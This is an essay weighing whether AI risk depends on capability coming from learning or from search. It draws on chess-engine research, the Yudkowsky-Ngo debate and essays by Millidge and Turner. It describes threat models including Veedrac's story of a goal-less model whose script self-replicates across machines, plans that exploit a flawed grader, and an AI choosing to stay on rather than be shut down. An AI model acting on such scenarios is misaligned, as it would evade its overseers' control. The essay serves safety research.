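# Does it matter for safety whether an AI capability comes from understanding or from brute search?

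## How the same ability can come from learning or from search

An AI system can solve a problem in two broad ways. It can produce an answer directly, using an ability that training stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network turns an input into an output. Or it can generate many possible answers and keep one that passes a check. Most advanced systems do some of both. AI safety researchers disagree about whether two systems with the same test score can carry different risks because one relies on learning and the other on search.

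Chess programs can find the same move by search or by learning. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes a position in which White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, after which White mates by moving a rook to h4. A conventional chess program finds the knight move by searching a tree of White's legal moves, Black's replies to each, and White's next moves. White is a piece down after the capture, but the program looks one move further, finds the checkmate, and so plays the knight to g6. The neural network studied in the paper chooses the same move without building a tree. It processes the board once and outputs a probability for every legal move, with the highest going to the knight move.

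The network's skill here is a learned capability, meaning that training stored it in the weights and the network can use it without trying and checking many candidates. The conventional program relies on inference-time search, using computation as it runs to generate, compare and discard candidate answers or plans. Some writers on AI safety call the first route amortised optimisation and the second direct optimisation.

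### How the main kinds of search work

Every search needs a verifier, something that accepts or rejects candidates. It may be a test suite, a proof checker, a simulator, a person, or a reward model (a network that predicts how people would rate an answer).

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest loop. A language model receives the same question n times, and because it picks its words partly at random, the answers differ. The verifier scores all n answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The model doesn't change, and no answer influences the next. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test, its attempts are independent, and the verifier never errs. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% for a hundred attempts. Someone who sees only the returned answers cannot tell this system from a model that solves 63% of the problems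 on the first try.

Tree search builds candidates step by step and can drop one before it is complete. In the classical version, minimax, a chess program looks some number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works back to the current position, assuming each side picks its best move. A refinement called alpha-beta pruning skips any branch that provably cannot beat one the program has already examined.

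Evolutionary program search works on whole programs over many rounds. To speed up a sorting routine, for example, the search starts from a routine that works and makes a few hundred altered copies, perhaps with a language model writing the alterations. It runs every copy on test lists, discards those that return the wrong order, and times the rest. The fastest are then copied and altered in the next round. After enough rounds, the best program may look nothing like the original.

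These methods also differ in how they choose what to try next. Blind generate-and-test takes candidates in a fixed or random order and uses the verifier only to discard failures. Guided search chooses candidates using earlier scores or a learned estimate of what looks promising. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the human world champion in 1997, was close to blind search, though it had handmade rules for cutting branches. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes it as a brute-force searcher of more than a hundred million positions a second. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, relies much more on guidance. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it examined 80 thousand positions a second against 70 million for Stockfish, then a champion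 conventional engine, and lost none of their 100 games. This comparison somewhat overstates AlphaZero's efficiency, since evaluating a position with a large network takes far more computation than a quick handmade evaluation, but learned guidance still replaced the examination of almost the whole search tree.

Best-of-n sampling is harder to classify as learning or search. It draws each sample independently, as in blind search, but from a trained model that already assigns most of its probability to sensible text. The same procedure using random characters could run for centuries without producing a proof.

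### A working sense of "understanding"

People often describe the learned route as understanding, which can start an argument about minds. For questions of safety, it is enough to define understanding as learned structure that lets a system handle new cases without trial and checking. This definition implies nothing about consciousness. Philosophers who disagree about whether machines understand chess can still agree on how a chess program will behave when an engineer switches off the search, installs a faulty verifier or sets up an unfamiliar position. Risk depends on these facts, and experiments can settle them.

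### Networks that learn from search

AlphaZero is an early and clear case of a system that mixes the routes. Its network takes a position and puts out a probability for each move, *p*, and an estimate of the final result, *v*, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. To choose a move, the program runs many simulations down the tree. At each step it favours moves that few simulations have visited, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to good positions so far. The share of visits that each first move collects gives a new set of probabilities, *π*. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game in this way, and when the game ends with result *z*, training adjusts the weights to reduce

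(*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p* + a penalty on large weights.

The first term brings the network's estimate closer to the actual result, and the second brings its immediate guess closer to the outcome of the search. The improved network then guides the next search, and this cycle repeats over 700,000 training steps. Distillation of search means training a model on the outputs that search selected, so that it later produces them directly.

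Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used distillation to remove search from play altogether. They collected 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They then trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict those estimates. To play, the network rates each legal move once, without examining possible replies, and the program plays the move with the highest rating. Against human opponents in fast games it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Memory cannot explain this result, because almost every game soon reaches positions that no earlier game contained, and only 1.33% of the test puzzles began from a board in the training data. In the working sense above, the network understands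 a good deal of chess.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament among several engines, some with search switched off. One was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead predicts that the stronger player takes about 91% of the points.

| System | Explicit search in play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
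| AlphaZero, move network alone | no | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, move network alone | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Network of Ruoss and colleagues | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The searchless network and the full AlphaZero score almost the same on puzzles. In the tournament, AlphaZero is rated 171 Elo points higher, which predicts that it would score about 73% against the network. Equal measured ability therefore always means equal on a particular test. As Ruoss and colleagues point out, the engines also differed in training and in the information they received, so search may not explain the whole gap.

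One weakness comes directly from the lack of search. When several moves all win easily, the network gives them the same top rating, and it has no record of its previous moves. It may start one forced mate, switch to another, and sometimes draw a won game. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by using Stockfish whenever the top five moves all looked certain to win.

The strongest chess programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 computer-chess ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both of which use search.

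### Search inside a network

A system without an external search tree may still do something like search internally. Jenner and colleagues looked for evidence of this in Leela's move network, which had learned from the search results of an earlier model. They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. Then they replaced the network's internal activity on one square at a time with activity from a slightly altered board and measured the effect on the output. The square where White's second move would land, h4 in the example above, affected the output far more than it should if the network only matched patterns in the current position. In one middle layer, disturbing that square reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction for the most sensitive of the unrelated squares was 0.55.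 A simple classifier could also predict White's second move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy.

This is evidence of look-ahead along one line of play, in puzzles selected to need it. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, which search would require. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that it does. When he disturbed the squares belonging to one of two promising lines, the network often switched to the other. He also found traces of moves up to seven ahead, counting both sides' moves, but the signal for the seventh was weak and the behaviour varied a lot with the type of position.

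In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) later examined which move the same network would choose after each of its layers. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output favored another, usually quieter, move. The look-ahead still worked in these positions, but late layers overrode it with a general preference for safe play. When the researchers weakened that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. They also ran the kind of search that produces the network's training data, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. So the network had learned a sound habit from search and applied it in rare positions where search would not have. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar lapse in a newer Leela network, which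 assigned 28.8% to a mate in one and 35.8% to a pawn capture.

The most complete account of planning inside a network comes from a simpler game, Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyses a network that learned the game by trial and error, with no planning program attached. The network stores a route for each box as activity on the squares of the board. It extends these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a route runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last steps, so another route can form. This is recognisably search, although nobody programmed it. When the researchers wiped the stored routes between moves, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%.

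Evidence for language models is thinner. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a later noun. In the larger Qwen-3 models, an internal feature for "accountant" helps produce "an", but even these models seldom planned far ahead when writing rhyming couplets. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise found that most of the models it tested, up to 70 billion parameters, carry information about upcoming text that they do not use. The signs of search are stronger in a model with a different design. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, tested one small model that passes its internal state through the same layers many times before answering. On 32% of 260 multiple-choice questions, it settled on one answer and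 then moved to another, though the new answer was correct only about half the time.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, combine learning and search more openly. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a rule-based verifier compared the final answers with the known solution or ran the code against test cases. Each attempt's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then made the above-average attempts more probable. This resembles best-of-n sampling, except that the selection changes the model's weights.

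During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on single attempts. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its steps and tried alternative approaches within a single answer, although nobody had shown it how. A vote among 16 sampled answers raised accuracy further, to 86.7%. Training had therefore selected among attempts, the trained model explored possibilities as it wrote, and the vote added another search across its answers.

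Other developers teach the exploration directly. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists methods that train language models on the written-out steps of a search program, including its dead ends. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for reasoning as, in part, "learning to search". The abilities of such a model can't be attributed to learning or search alone. It has learned to search, partly from the results of earlier searches, and its developers can still decide how much more search to add when it is used.

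The mix of learning and search still varies a great deal, and a test score doesn't show it. Two systems can have equal scores even if one relies almost entirely on its weights and the other on a hundred attempts and a good verifier. They could differ in what happens when the verifier is wrong, whether a trick that fools it disappears with the discarded candidates or stays in the model, how well people can follow the answer, and how much they would improve with more computation. Which of these differences, if any, changes the risk?

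## The view that only the capability matters

One view is that the risk from an AI system depends on what it can do, and that whether it does this through understanding or brute search is an engineering detail.

The simplest argument for this view is that the harm comes from a system's outputs. Suppose two AI systems each produce an exploit, a program that uses a flaw in some software to break into the computers running it. One system writes its exploit in a single attempt, while the other writes ten thousand programs, tests each against a private copy of the software, and keeps the only one that works. If the two exploits are identical, they can do the same damage to a hospital's patient records, regardless of how many attempts each system needed.

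This argument favours a mechanism-blind assessment, which looks only at what a system can do. The assessor sets dangerous tasks, counts how many the system completes, and compares the result with a limit, much as company and government rules with capability thresholds do. This assessment can still account for search. A model that needs a hundred attempts to solve 63% of problems gives that ability to anyone who can run the attempts and check the answers. A careful assessor therefore tests the model with search switched on, records the higher figure, and treats it like any other system that scores 63%.

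### A machine without intelligence can be dangerous

It may seem odd to treat a system that understands a subject the same as one that blindly looks things up. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine of the second kind. Its programmers write down every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one party's replies all make sense. To keep those replies consistent, they might give the answers that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence. When the person types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one, and prints its fourth. It continues this way for the hour.

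The machine gives a sensible reply to whatever the person types. Block still concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever remark it prints. He argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Nobody could build the full machine. Block considered an objection that assumes there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences. There would then be 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He needed the machine only to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means.

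Suppose that someone asks the machine how to make a poison gas, and the stored reply is a correct recipe. The recipe works as well as one from an expert chemist. Anyone deciding whether to let the public use the machine needs to know that it contains the recipe, and can ignore whether it thinks. Even if Block is right that the mechanism matters to intelligence, it doesn't follow that the mechanism matters to danger.

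### Veedrac's story of a model without goals

The exploit and the recipe are cases of misuse, where a person wants the harmful output. AI safety researchers also worry about systems that cause harm nobody asked for, and they often attribute this danger to goals a system might acquire in training. The pseudonymous writer Veedrac argued in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) that a system can be dangerous without such goals.

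In the story, a developer has a very capable language model. The model has no wants and no memory between uses. It processes each input in one pass, equivalent to perhaps ten seconds of human thought, and has no information about its situation beyond what is in the prompt. The developer asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. The developer then asks for a better way, and the model responds with a short script, a list of commands for a computer to run.

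The script prompts the model for a list of ways to get paperclips. For each one, it separately prompts the model for code to carry it out, then runs that code, whatever it is, and moves to the next.

The prompt described a smart and helpful language model, and it is common knowledge that such models can turn simple ideas into working code, so a script that uses one is a good answer to the question. Giving this answer requires no hidden motive. The script is also a crude agent, since it has a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it.

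The developer reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the developer had run it. The code might have crashed or placed a dozen unwanted orders. In the worst case, one of the model's replies includes a suggestion to measure the time left and pass it to later requests. The script has no way of doing this, so the new code recreates the whole script with the change included. Further replies improve the copies, which spread to other machines using commands saved on the developer's computer. The programs duplicate much of each other's work until one group starts storing its results in a database. That group becomes better organised than the others and shuts them down.

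The model's weights stay the same throughout, while the programs around it vary, compete and improve, a process close to evolutionary program search. One answer and one careless user were enough to turn a system that began as pure learned capability into a search. An assessor who had classified the model as "learning only" would have gained little from the label.

In Veedrac's metaphor, the tiger is "optimality", meaning the ability to find extremely effective answers, and agents are merely its teeth. Banning particular methods doesn't remove the ability. If the developer forbids the model to call itself, the model can recommend calling a different one. If the developer asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the most effective advice may be a design for self-replicating machines, which could kill everyone if somebody sent them the wrong instructions.

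### The argument that the danger lies in the plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had made a related argument about search in his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). It describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time repeatedly until a chosen outcome occurs. Suppose its owner, who cannot rescue his mother from a burning building himself, sets the device to stop resetting once she is far from the building's centre. A rescue by firefighters would meet this condition, but so would an explosion that threw her body into the street. The device only generates outcomes and checks them against the condition, without a mind or any learning.

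In September 2021, Yudkowsky debated the point online with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI. Yudkowsky asked people to picture an AI that maximises paperclips as a malfunctioning time machine whose outputs happen to lead to more paperclips. Suppose one such output leads to tiny machines that kill the programmers and then make paperclips. The danger comes from a fact about the world, which is that those machines would produce more paperclips. Any search strong enough to find the best output would find that one. He concluded that "it is the search itself that is dangerous" once it is strong enough, whatever the details of the planning.

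Ngo suggested that a system would be safer if it only solved hypothetical problems and wrote down plans without carrying them out. Yudkowsky agreed that it might be somewhat safer, but argued that an operator could describe the real world to it as the hypothetical problem. Its plans would then be as dangerous as any other planner's, though nothing inside the system had changed. He also thought it made little difference whether a machine sent its design straight to a laboratory or a person retyped it into an email.

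*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), by Raymond Arnold, extends the argument through a lightly fictionalised conversation between Arnold and John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher. Wentworth asks Arnold to imagine a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans fail. Those near the top tend to involve gathering money, equipment and influence, because these help with almost any difficult task. Few of them also protect everything people care about, since "gather resources" is a short instruction and a full description of human values would be very long. A search that ranks plans only by their chance of success will therefore tend to return a harmful one.

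This argument makes no assumption about who or what ranks the plans. Arnold suggests that people could read the plans and reject the unfriendly ones. Wentworth answers that the number of possible plans is exponentially large, and that acceptable plans are rare even among those that work. He thinks the hard part is finding an acceptable plan, and that it is a mistake to place the problem in the AI "as opposed to in the actual raw difficulty of the search".

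### Hard tasks that need no dangerous plan

Ngo replied to Arnold's dialogue by replacing curing cancer with other tasks. His list runs from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy, with writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a billion-dollar company in between. The wording of the argument fits each task equally well. For chess the conclusion is plainly false, since engines have beaten grandmasters for decades without trying to seize anything. Ngo guessed that it was also false for the Riemann hypothesis, but granted that it might hold for taking over the galaxy. The argument gives no way to tell whether the conclusion holds for tasks between these extremes.

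The reply works because a task can be called "hard" merely because people find it hard. Evolution did not equip humans well for chess and many other kinds of abstract thought, so a machine can surpass them at these without any talent for gaining power. Ngo wanted to know how agent-like the first AI able to do a given task will be. We learn little about this from the fact that a very capable and very agent-like system might misbehave on the task.

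One commenter on Arnold's dialogue proposed that a task is safe when it is easy or cut off from the real world. Ngo asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Another commenter pointed out that programmers can describe a chess engine's whole world, which consists of board positions and legal moves. A general system told to beat a grandmaster, and able to act outside the board, might drug the opponent. Even a commenter who largely agreed with Wentworth thought that "a stupid amount of high-speed trial and error" might plausibly cure cancer. In that case, brute search would be the safe way to reach one of the list's most valuable goals.

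Stockfish's search is strong, but it has endangered nobody because it considers only chess moves. Strong search becomes dangerous when it ranges over actions in the real world. An assessor who counts only chess victories cannot tell an engine limited to the board from a system that would consider the drug.

Even Yudkowsky allows that, for theorem-proving, the way a system gets its capability affects how dangerous it is. In the debate with Ngo, he granted that a "shallow mind" might prove a famous open theorem through wide memory and deep search, without the kind of general reasoning he fears. He wasn't sure this would work, but he thought it plausibly much easier to build a superhuman theorem-prover of this sort that wasn't an agent. He objected that no such proof would protect the world from other dangerous AI systems, and that the tasks that would protect it require a more general mind.

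Yudkowsky still holds that only the capability matters when the work is more powerful. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, discussed this with him in November 2021 after drafting a summary of the debate. The draft mentioned the hope that AI built from many narrow, shallow rules of thumb could do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Yudkowsky replied that AI systems able to do better alignment research would be dangerous because of the power of that work, whichever way they did it. Shah agreed that AI capable of planning far-reaching changes is a major source of danger, but he was more optimistic. He reasoned that a written plan causes a catastrophe only if the people carrying it out fail to see where it leads, and that this might delay disaster until AI was capable enough to make the world safer. He also thought there was a fair chance that the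 planning would aim at an acceptable goal without much special effort.

### Does every strong search end in the same place?

Veedrac's argument drew a different kind of criticism from a commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The commenter wrote that the post seemed to start with an intuition, build elaborate explanations of it, and present the result as an argument. This complaint was mainly about readers who had endorsed the post without looking beneath its metaphors. The commenter also rejected the claim that how agent-like a system is has nothing to do with how strongly it optimises, calling it false on any reasonable definition of the two properties.

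The criticism is fair on the available evidence. Veedrac's story shows how a system without goals could start a dangerous process, but Veedrac decides at each step that the next program works. The printed script would fail because it misspells the variable that holds each suggestion, leaving the suggestion blank in every request for code. Developers now routinely run language models in loops that write and execute code, as in the first half of the story, but the runaway growth in the second half remains fiction.

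"Optimality" is also too broad a word for the source of the danger. Someone could measure a piece of wood to the nearest atom, and the output would be a harmless number. One sensible reply is that actions in the world leave much more room for surprising solutions than a measurement does. But this attributes the danger more to the size of the space of possible solutions than to how good the chosen solution is.

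Wentworth's argument has a related gap, because it counts the plans that exist, while a real search can only return plans that something proposes. The Outcome Pump illustrates the difference. It replays events until it gets a success, so it returns each kind of success in proportion to its initial probability. Suppose firefighters had a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the mother, and an explosion had a 1 in 10,000 chance of throwing her clear. The device would deliver a rescue by firefighters in 99% of cases. If the owner demanded that she be out within ten seconds, the chance of such a rescue might fall to 1 in 10 million. If the chance of the explosion stayed the same, the device would deliver the explosion 99.9% of the time.

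These invented numbers support both sides. Yudkowsky is right that a demanding enough target makes ordinary solutions rare and strange ones common. But how demanding the target must be depends on what the search draws from, which is part of the mechanism. A language model trained on human writing mostly generates the kinds of plans people have written about, while a program that assembles actions at random has no such bias. So two searches can use the same verifier and succeed equally often, but return different kinds of plans.

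### Behaviour nobody has observed

The argument from outputs is sound for outputs that already exist, but an assessor has to decide whether a system is safe before it has produced most of its outputs.

"Capability" can mean everything a system would do in every possible situation, or it can mean what it did in a test. If we knew a system's capability in the first sense, knowing its mechanism would add nothing. Block built his example on this sense by asking about systems that match in all their actual and potential behaviour. No tester can confirm such a match. A billion hour-long conversations with his machine would cover only 10⁻¹⁴⁹¹ of the possible ones. To say anything about the rest, the tester must assume something about what produces the replies.

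A person who has talked sensibly for an hour can usually go on for another minute, but a machine with an hour of stored conversation has nothing left to print once the hour is over. The programmers could store two hours instead, but they would still have to set some limit in advance. Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argued against Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows that it lacks intelligence, rather than its internal process. If he is right, a tester could in principle expose the machine from its behaviour alone, but would still need to know what to test.

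Block gives another example that fits the safety question well. Jones, who may know little about chess, plays two grandmasters at once, taking white against one and black against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game. He is certain to score one point out of two, either from a win and a loss or from two draws, and a spectator might take him for a genius. If either grandmaster goes home, Jones is helpless. The spectator couldn't predict this from the scores, but anyone who knows his method could.

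Real systems differ in less extreme ways. The searchless chess network matched the full AlphaZero on puzzles but not in tournament play. The two systems that wrote the exploit could also differ. The second system's 9,999 failures had no consequences when it tested its programs on a private copy of the software. If it had no copy and had to try them on the hospital's live server, the failures might set off an alarm long before one of the programs worked, whereas the first system would need only one attempt.

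A learned ability can also extend beyond what it was tested on. In the debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky gave the example of a system that learns to drive red cars, which will almost certainly be able to drive blue ones too, even if nobody trained it to. A table of memorised journeys in red cars might pass the same driving test and be useless for anything else. Since both systems get the same score, we have to know how each one works to have a reason to expect that one of them can drive a blue car.

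A defender of mechanism-blind assessment can reply that assessors should test more widely, with blue cars, live servers, and search switched on and off. Thorough testing would catch many of these differences. But an assessor can try only a few conditions and needs some reason for choosing them. One who doesn't know that a system relies on a verifier has no particular reason to test what happens when the verifier is wrong.

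## The view that search is the more dangerous source

Some AI safety researchers think a system that searches is more likely than a learned system to do something both new and harmful. In his 2022 essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge argued that a learned system mostly stays close to the examples in its training data, while a search with enough computing power can find whatever scores highest, even if it is unlike those examples.

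### Direct and amortised optimisation

Direct optimisation computes the best action for the case at hand. Let *x* be the situation, *y* a possible answer, and *s*(*y*; *x*) the score of that answer in that situation. The system returns

*y*\*(*x*) = the *y* that maximises *s*(*y*; *x*).

A chess program that searches a tree of moves does this approximately, and starts afresh in every position.

Amortised optimisation fits a function to past solutions and then applies it. The developer collects a dataset *D* of situations paired with good answers, and trains a network *g* by adjusting its weights *φ*:

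*φ*\* = the *φ* that minimises the average of *L*(*y*, *g*(*x*; *φ*)) over all pairs (*x*, *y*) in *D*.

Here *L* is a loss, which measures how far the network's answer is from the recorded one. In a new situation, the system computes *g*(*x*; *φ*\*) without using the score *s*. The name comes from spreading a cost over time, since one round of training that takes a lot of computation lets the system produce many answers that each take little.

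Millidge gave his definitions for a special case in statistics, and his formulas contained errors. The version on his blog maximises the loss when it should minimise it. Commenters noticed, and one proposed a general form close to the one above. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, defines the same two ideas with an objective to minimise instead of a score to maximise. As an example of the time that learning can save, he reports that a trained network solved a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

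### Why Millidge thought learning was safer

As a direct optimiser gets more computing power, it examines more possible actions, and the best one it finds may look nothing like its earlier choices. Millidge concluded that there is no limit to how far its behaviour can change. With infinite computing power, it would choose the highest-scoring of all possible actions.

An amortised optimiser with infinite computing power would instead end up with a perfect model of the answers in its data. Millidge applied this to a proposal for using language models to help with safety research, in which someone asks a future model for a textbook from 2100 on how to make AI safe. The training data contain no such book, but they do contain guesses from people in 2022 about what one might say. A better model would therefore imitate those guesses more faithfully.

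This limit also makes the learned system seem safe. If dangerous answers are very rare in the data, a larger and better-trained network should give them a very low probability. The main remaining risk is misgeneralisation, in which the network gives a dangerous answer more probability than the data support. Millidge thought developers could, at least in theory, work out how such a system would behave in unfamiliar situations before releasing it.

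He also expected learned systems to have fewer sudden jumps in ability. A chess program that searches can play extremely well with only the rules and a lot of computing power, whereas a network that learns from examples needs millions of games. Learned models also tend to improve along power laws, so each gain takes a larger increase in data and computation than the last. A developer would therefore have some warning before a learned system became much more capable, but the owner of a search program could give it a hundred times as much computing power overnight.

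### Choosing the best plan by a flawed score

If past behaviour doesn't limit a search, its safety depends on the score it maximises. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner and his co-author Garrett Baker argued that nobody is likely to find a score good enough to make such a search safe. Their essay considers a system in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. Suppose the owner wants diamonds, and the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. The actor selects plans only for their ratings, so it may choose one that the grader badly overrates.

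A small invented example shows how this works. There are five plans, and the grader is nearly right about four of them.

| Plan | Diamonds it would produce | Grader's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Run the old press | 90 | 88 |
| Repair the old press | 110 | 105 |
| Buy a second press | 120 | 125 |
| Build a new kind of press | 150 | 140 |
| Cut glass to look like diamonds | 0 | 1,000 |

A system that considers all five plans chooses the glass and produces no diamonds. A system that picks a plan at random, without using the grader, produces 94 on average. The more plans the system considers before taking the one with the highest estimate, the worse it does:

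| Plans considered, drawn at random | Average estimate for the chosen plan | Average number of diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 292 | 94 |
| 2 | 478 | 80 |
| 3 | 655 | 57 |
| 4 | 828 | 30 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0 |

The owner sees only the estimates, so would think every increase in search had been an improvement. Statisticians call the general effect the optimiser's curse. When someone picks the highest of many imperfect estimates, that estimate is likely to be too high.

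Making the grader more accurate has limited benefit because the number of possible plans grows so fast with their length. With ten choices at each step, there are 10²⁰ twenty-step plans, so the grader will misjudge some of them even if its mistakes are very rare. Turner and Baker imagine graders who are enhanced humans with 5,000 years to think about each plan. They argue that some plan would still damage the graders' judgement and make them give it an enormous score. A commenter replied that he would spend the first 4,999 years improving himself and his tools, then refuse to look at the plan if he still felt unsafe. Turner answered that this works only if the whole grading procedure has no exploitable flaw.

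The argument applies to systems that choose actions to get high ratings. Turner compares two schoolchildren. One wants to work hard, and the other wants to follow plans that his mother would rate as hard work. They behave alike at first. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so she slightly overrates plans that put him near the teacher. As the child who plans for her ratings gets cleverer, he finds this quirk and many others. The child who wants to work hard has no reason to look for them. Turner therefore doesn't object to using a grader in training, as long as the trained system doesn't choose actions by searching for high grades.

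### Replies to Turner

No real planner examines every possible plan. Turner agrees, and says he usually considers three at most. Suppose one plan in a million fools the grader. A planner that draws three plans at random has about a 3 in a million chance of finding one, while a planner that draws a million has a 63% chance. This is a good reason to limit a search. But a capable planner's three plans come from a learned process rather than a random draw. If that process learned from the same grader, a plan that exploits the grader may be among the three.

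*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, argues that a system is more likely to exploit a model that helps to oversee it when it has an incentive, for example because the helper provides its training signal. The likelihood also depends on how much computing power is available for finding an exploit. By this account, the danger Turner describes can arise from a learned system's training, even if the system does no search when people use it.

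Another reply is that a sensible planner would allow for uncertainty instead of always taking the plan with the highest score. One commenter on Turner's essay recommended softmax, a rule that chooses each plan with probability proportional to *e*^(score/*T*), where *T* is a constant and a larger *T* makes the choice more random. In the diamond example, softmax with *T* set to 200 would still choose the glass about 95% of the time. The rule helps when scores are close together and the differences are mostly noise, but a plan whose score is hugely overestimated will still usually be chosen. Another commenter made the same point about an AI deciding whether to let people shut it down. If the AI estimates that staying on is vastly better, softmax will almost always choose staying on, just as a strict maximum would.

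Commenters also worried about competition, since an AI that searches less thoroughly might lose to one that searches more. Turner thinks the more thorough searcher is at a disadvantage, because a system that considers every plan has to put effort into defending its own judgement against the worst ones, while a sensible system wouldn't generate them in the first place. His answer is persuasive for literal search over all plans, which is infeasible anyway, but less so for the choices developers actually face, such as whether to sample ten answers or a thousand when the larger number gets a better test score.

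The most damaging reply is that humans consider few plans and don't try to fool themselves, yet they join cults and adopt destructive ideologies. If a modest amount of search can find such ideas, an AI that does as much thinking as a whole society might find many more. Turner answered that in most such cases other people are trying to persuade the victim, but he accepted that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had thought.

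### Does a learned system stay near its data?

In a postscript, Millidge recognised a problem with his distinction, which is that the best way for a network to predict good answers might be to search internally. Developers could then get a direct optimiser without knowing it. He thought this was difficult for the networks of the time, because they processed each input in a fixed number of steps and couldn't branch as a tree search does. One commenter thought he was too confident about what a search requires.

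Later experiments partly support the commenter. The Leela chess network looks ahead within a single fixed pass, and the Sokoban network extends routes and erases failed ones, which shows that a system can search without a separate search program. These are narrow games, though, and looking a few moves ahead is far from planning in the real world. Another commenter warned against the opposite mistake of assuming that a system must be searching if it seems to pursue a goal. Training can produce the same behavior by giving the system a set of useful habits.

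Critics also objected to the idea that a model is safe because it only models a distribution. A distribution can describe almost any behaviour, including a very dangerous agent's. A perfect model of swindlers' letters, for example, would write letters that defraud people as well as the originals do. Safety then depends on what the dataset contains, and one commenter asked whether removing everything harmful from a huge dataset would be any easier than removing harmful plans from a search. Even with a good dataset, developers can't predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs just from knowing how its errors shrink on familiar ones. Millidge's essay gave little support for the claim that developers could predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

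Reinforcement learning causes a bigger difficulty. In this kind of training, the system tries things and the developer rewards what works, so the system generates its own data. Amos points out that a developer can train an amortised model without any recorded solutions by using the objective itself. In terms of a score, the training then looks for

*φ*\* = the *φ* that maximises the average of *s*(*g*(*x*; *φ*); *x*) over the situations *x*.

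The flawed score has replaced the dataset of good answers in the formula. The network still answers in one pass, so it is still amortised, but it has no set of safe examples to stay near. By playing against itself, AlphaZero learned moves that no human had shown it. It needed millions of games, but that did little to slow it down because a computer can play them quickly.

### What has changed since 2022

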